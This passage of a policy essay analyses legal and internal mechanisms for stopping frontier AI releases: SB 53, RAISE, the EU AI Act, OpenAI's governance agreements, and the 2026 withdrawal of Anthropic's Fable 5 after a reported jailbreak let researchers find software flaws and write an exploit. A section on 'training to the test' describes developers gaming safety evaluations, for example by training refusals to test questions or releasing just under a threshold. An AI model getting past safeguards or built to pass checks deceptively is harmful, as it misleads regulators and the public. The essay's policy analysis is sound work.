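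The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A legislative summary of late amendments shows the maximum had been $10 million. If waiting for the filter would cost a company $20 million in sales, the company would save money by releasing the model and paying the fine. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits may deter it more than the fine.

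The same amendments made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm, which excludes many near misses. They also removed the law's whistleblower protections for contractors, who include some red-teamers. Companies confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. Officials might therefore learn of an alarming finding, but SB 53 gives them no power to stop the model.

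No penalty under SB 53 has become public. The best-known complaint came from the Midas Project in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI adopted the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under the law. The new document omits several of the older one's stricter promises. There is no evidence that the complaint prompted this. But SB 53 gives every company a reason to leave out strict promises, because it penalizes companies for breaking their promises and not for making weak ones.

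New York's RAISE Act, which also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer it and can write detailed rules, a power California's law doesn't provide in the same way. The attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

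Legislators in both states had voted for stronger bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its 2025 RAISE bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She obtained amendments that brought it into line with SB 53, which has no such ban.

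### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting a regulator order a company to withdraw a model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2, 2025. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce those duties from August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

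The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. A scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model. If testing raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or have the company withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine in court.

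A company still doesn't need the Commission's consent to launch a model, and in most cases it makes the first judgement about risk itself. Companies that sign the code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, promise to proceed only if they find a model's risks acceptable and to send the Commission a report explaining why. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act.

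The European rules also apply after launch. OpenAI has committed to updating its report to the Commission if it has reason to think its case for a model's safety no longer holds, for instance after further training or a serious incident. Every six months, it will also consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. With models changing so quickly, that exception could apply often.

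The Commission's powers are only four months old, and there is no publicly known case of it using them to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI, so the company needed them not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. In exchange, it agreed that its Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

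This duty is broader than a capability threshold because the committee's judgement alone can trigger it. A tester's concern that isn't reflected in any score, like the one about the GPT-4o update in 2025, could in principle stop a launch. But the agreements don't oblige the committee to act on any particular finding, and the chief executive's staff supply most of its information.

The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its undertakings, but there is no public record of the committee's decisions, so they would probably have to ask for one. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified about two formal requests for delay. He didn't say whether either came after the agreements, and these were requests rather than orders, so it is unknown whether the committee has ever used its power to halt a release.

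| Mechanism | What creates the duty | What the company must do | Who enforces it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's own framework | Follow it | California's attorney general | Complaints, but no public penalty |
| RAISE Act | The company's own framework | Follow it | New York's attorney general and financial regulator | None, in force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A systemic risk | Reduce it, or withdraw the model if ordered | European Commission | No known order against a model |
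| OpenAI agreements | A decision by the board committee | Add safeguards or halt the release | Two attorneys general | Two requests for delay, at unknown dates |

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In 2026, the US government used a law written for other purposes to force Anthropic to withdraw a model. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls.

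The letter required a license before any foreign national could have access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

A safety finding was behind the order, though the letter didn't describe it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone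 would halt nearly all new releases.

Anthropic then ran the tasks on weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If accurate, this is strong evidence against withdrawing Fable 5, because a withdrawal can't keep an ability from attackers who can get it elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but a group of security experts also wrote that the jailbreak worked on other models, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. The government may have had other evidence that it didn't publish.

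The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On June 26 the government let a small group of organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

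Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that government testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, one narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw the model. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which was deciding whether to lift its order while the testers judged the safeguards.

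Anthropic and the government also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious the finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on these points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much skill and effort it takes to use;
- how easily someone could discover it.

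By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first point. If officials disagreed, a scale agreed on before the release would have let them explain why. But companies that sell models are writing this scale, and they will be tempted to write it so that few findings count as serious.

### GPT-5.6 and a request that was hard to refuse

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the government limited another release without issuing an order. Two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

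OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear that the company would have preferred a broad launch. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House cleared a broad release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI scheduled it for July 9, so the request delayed the broad release by about two weeks.

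No published finding explains the request. OpenAI's own tests put the model below its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The model found bugs in the code of the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI gave its uncertainty about such tests as a reason for a phased release and said that government control over access shouldn't become the long-term default.

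OpenAI followed the request, although it was legally only advisory. The company had just seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this worked as an implicit threat. That is plausible, though OpenAI had been discussing the model with the government for a month and might have agreed anyway. The case suggests that advisers can gain influence from a power they don't use if the company believes they might use it.

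An executive order of June 2 promised a voluntary framework for early government access and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but still hadn't published it on October 13 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Companies outside the process can't know which result would lead officials to hold back a model.

### The bills before Congress

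*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) describes three bills that would create a legal power to stop a release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government testers inside companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, even before the company used it internally. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Congress has passed none of them, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

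### How many false alarms are too many?

The most common objection to binding findings is that tests are too crude to decide a release, and the Fable 5 episode illustrates it. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales over what may have been a false alarm. Developers and regulators can work out at least roughly when such losses are worth accepting.

Suppose companies plan 100 releases, of which five are dangerous. A test flags four of the dangerous models and ten of the 95 safe ones, so four of its 14 warnings are right. If each delay costs $20 million, a rule that delays every flagged release costs $280 million. If each dangerous release would have done $1 billion of damage and companies use the delays to fix the faults, the rule prevents $4 billion of damage, so it is well worth having even though most of the warnings are wrong.

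Now suppose only one release in 1,000 is dangerous. The same test would flag about 105 safe models for every 1,000 releases and have an 80 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. The delays would cost about $2.1 billion and prevent $0.8 billion of damage on average, so the rule would cost more than it saves.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between a new chatbot voice and a model that can hack into banks. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that lets a single test result stop any release. It is much weaker if a warning only triggers a second test within a week, because each false alarm then does little harm. False alarms are also a problem when findings are advisory, since an executive who has seen many of them may ignore the next warning.

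### Training to the test

A developer whose sales depend on a test has reason to improve the score in whatever way is easiest. It could train the model to refuse the kinds of question in the test, even if the model still answers similar dangerous questions. It could also release a model just below a threshold and add abilities later through tools. Companies have already softened thresholds that only they enforced, and a legal penalty would give them more reason to do so.

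Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 shows how hard this can be to judge. The government had objected to one technique, and Anthropic's 99 percent figure measures only how well the new filter blocks that technique. Anthropic had good reason to fix the reported fault first, and CAISI tested the safeguards more widely, but a company that only wanted to end a ban could have stopped after fixing that fault.

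Regulators can reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret, changing them often and having someone other than the developer run the test. They can also test the model as customers will use it, with its tools attached. None of this removes the incentive, so binding tests would need continual maintenance by people who understand the models about as well as the developer does.

Such people are scarce in government. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts. According to PYMNTS, he called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Slow hiring and rulemaking are a serious weakness when a regulator has to judge a new kind of model every few months.

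Testers whose findings can stop a release will also come under more pressure from companies. The measures that worked on Gujarat's pollution auditors should help, but a government tester may also need protection from a minister or commerce secretary who wants a particular answer.

### Power over releases can serve other ends

Officials who can block a model's release can ask for things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, similarly worries that an administration could give one party early access to a model before an election, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while delaying a competitor's.

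Some observers think this has already happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the June order had less to do with the jailbreak than with the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The dispute is real, and the public evidence for the order is thin, so the suspicion is reasonable. But the government restored the models within three weeks and also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute. Outsiders can't settle the question because the government never published its reasons.

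This objection is the most serious, but it applies mainly to secret and unlimited discretion. An official who must cite a published standard, disclose the finding and defend the decision before a judge has less room to punish enemies or favor friends. Both organizations that suffered or criticized the June order accept some power of this kind. Anthropic wants a transparent legal process, based on technical facts, for blocking unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

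### When rivals won't wait

The main argument for binding findings is that executives are most likely to reject advice when they would lose the most by following it. For example, suppose advisers at two competing companies both recommend a three-month delay. If both companies wait, each gains 8, in whatever units its executives care about. If neither waits, each gains only 5, because an accident becomes more likely. If only one waits, it gains 2, while the other takes most of the customers and gains 10.

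Each chief executive does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If the rival waits, releasing brings 10 instead of 8, and if the rival releases, it brings 5 instead of 2. So both release and get 5, although both would have preferred to wait together. Better advice doesn't help, since neither doubts the advice. A rule that makes both companies wait gives each of them 8.

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause and OpenAI's clause about rivals both fit this model. Internal advice has delayed launches and improved filters. But no reviewer or hired tester is publicly known to have made a company withdraw its leading model from every customer against its executives' judgement, which the Commerce Department did in one evening.

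A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) drew the same conclusion in a September letter to the Senate. It argued that companies decide how far voluntary testing can go, and asked for mandatory standards and independent audits. Several signatories campaign for AI regulation, so the coalition's position was predictable, but evaluators report the same limits on access in their own work.

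A rule helps the two companies only if it applies to both, and American law doesn't bind a Chinese developer. The security experts who defended Fable 5 warned that removing a model useful to defenders was dangerous while the country's adversaries were advancing. If a foreign rival is close behind and has no similar rule, a country that binds its own companies is like the company that waits alone. That is a good reason to seek an international agreement but a weaker one to reject domestic rules, because many accidents would hurt people at home whatever a rival did.

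Rules about release also don't cover models that a company never releases, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, and blocking a release might encourage the company to use the model more heavily internally.

### Ways to make advice harder to ignore

One option between advice that an executive can ignore and a government license is "comply or explain", which British regulators have long used for corporate governance. A listed company may depart from the code if it publishes its reasons. Under a similar rule, an AI company would publish each major safety recommendation and say whether it had followed it. The public answer can still be vague, as Meta's replies to its Oversight Board show.

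The rule would work better if the adviser wrote the summary of its own advice. The safety panel at the invented company that planned a June 1 launch might write, "Nobody has tried to break the filter, and we advise waiting until someone has." The chief executive would then have to explain why an untested filter was good enough, because saying that the company takes safety seriously wouldn't be a convincing answer. Readers could return to that explanation if the filter failed.

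Publishing dissents would help when the panel is divided. If seven members support a release and three oppose it, the three could explain why in an appendix to the system card. Executives and other companies would learn which doubts remained, and later events would show whose judgement was better. The panel could leave names and dangerous technical details out of the public version and give the full version to a regulator.

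Publication could also make advisers more careful about what they write down. A dissent would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued the company, so its lawyers might encourage staff to raise doubts by phone. A rule that requires dissents should therefore protect the people who write them, and an outside evaluator should be able to interview panel members privately.

A stronger option is a veto that only the board can lift. If the panel objects on May 25, for example, the launch stops automatically, and the board has 14 days to hear both sides and vote. If the board upholds the objection, the company adds the safeguards. If it lifts the objection, the launch goes ahead a week late, and the minutes record which directors voted to lift it. The deadline prevents the panel from blocking a launch by delaying its work, the kind of filibuster OpenAI was worried about.

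This arrangement changes what happens if nobody acts. A panel that can only advise has to persuade a busy executive to stop a launch that is already under way, whereas with the veto, the executive has to persuade the board to restart it. The board could still overrule a mistaken panel, so a false alarm would delay the release by days instead of months.

The veto would do little at a company whose chief executive controls the board, and even independent directors may worry about a rival's launch. It also needs protection, since a board that dislikes it could later abolish it. A company could let a body like Anthropic's trust block such changes, or it could put the veto in its published framework. Abandoning the veto without first amending the framework could then violate SB 53. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general already provide much of this structure, but OpenAI has not said whether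 an objection from its Safety Advisory Group must reach the committee that can halt a release.
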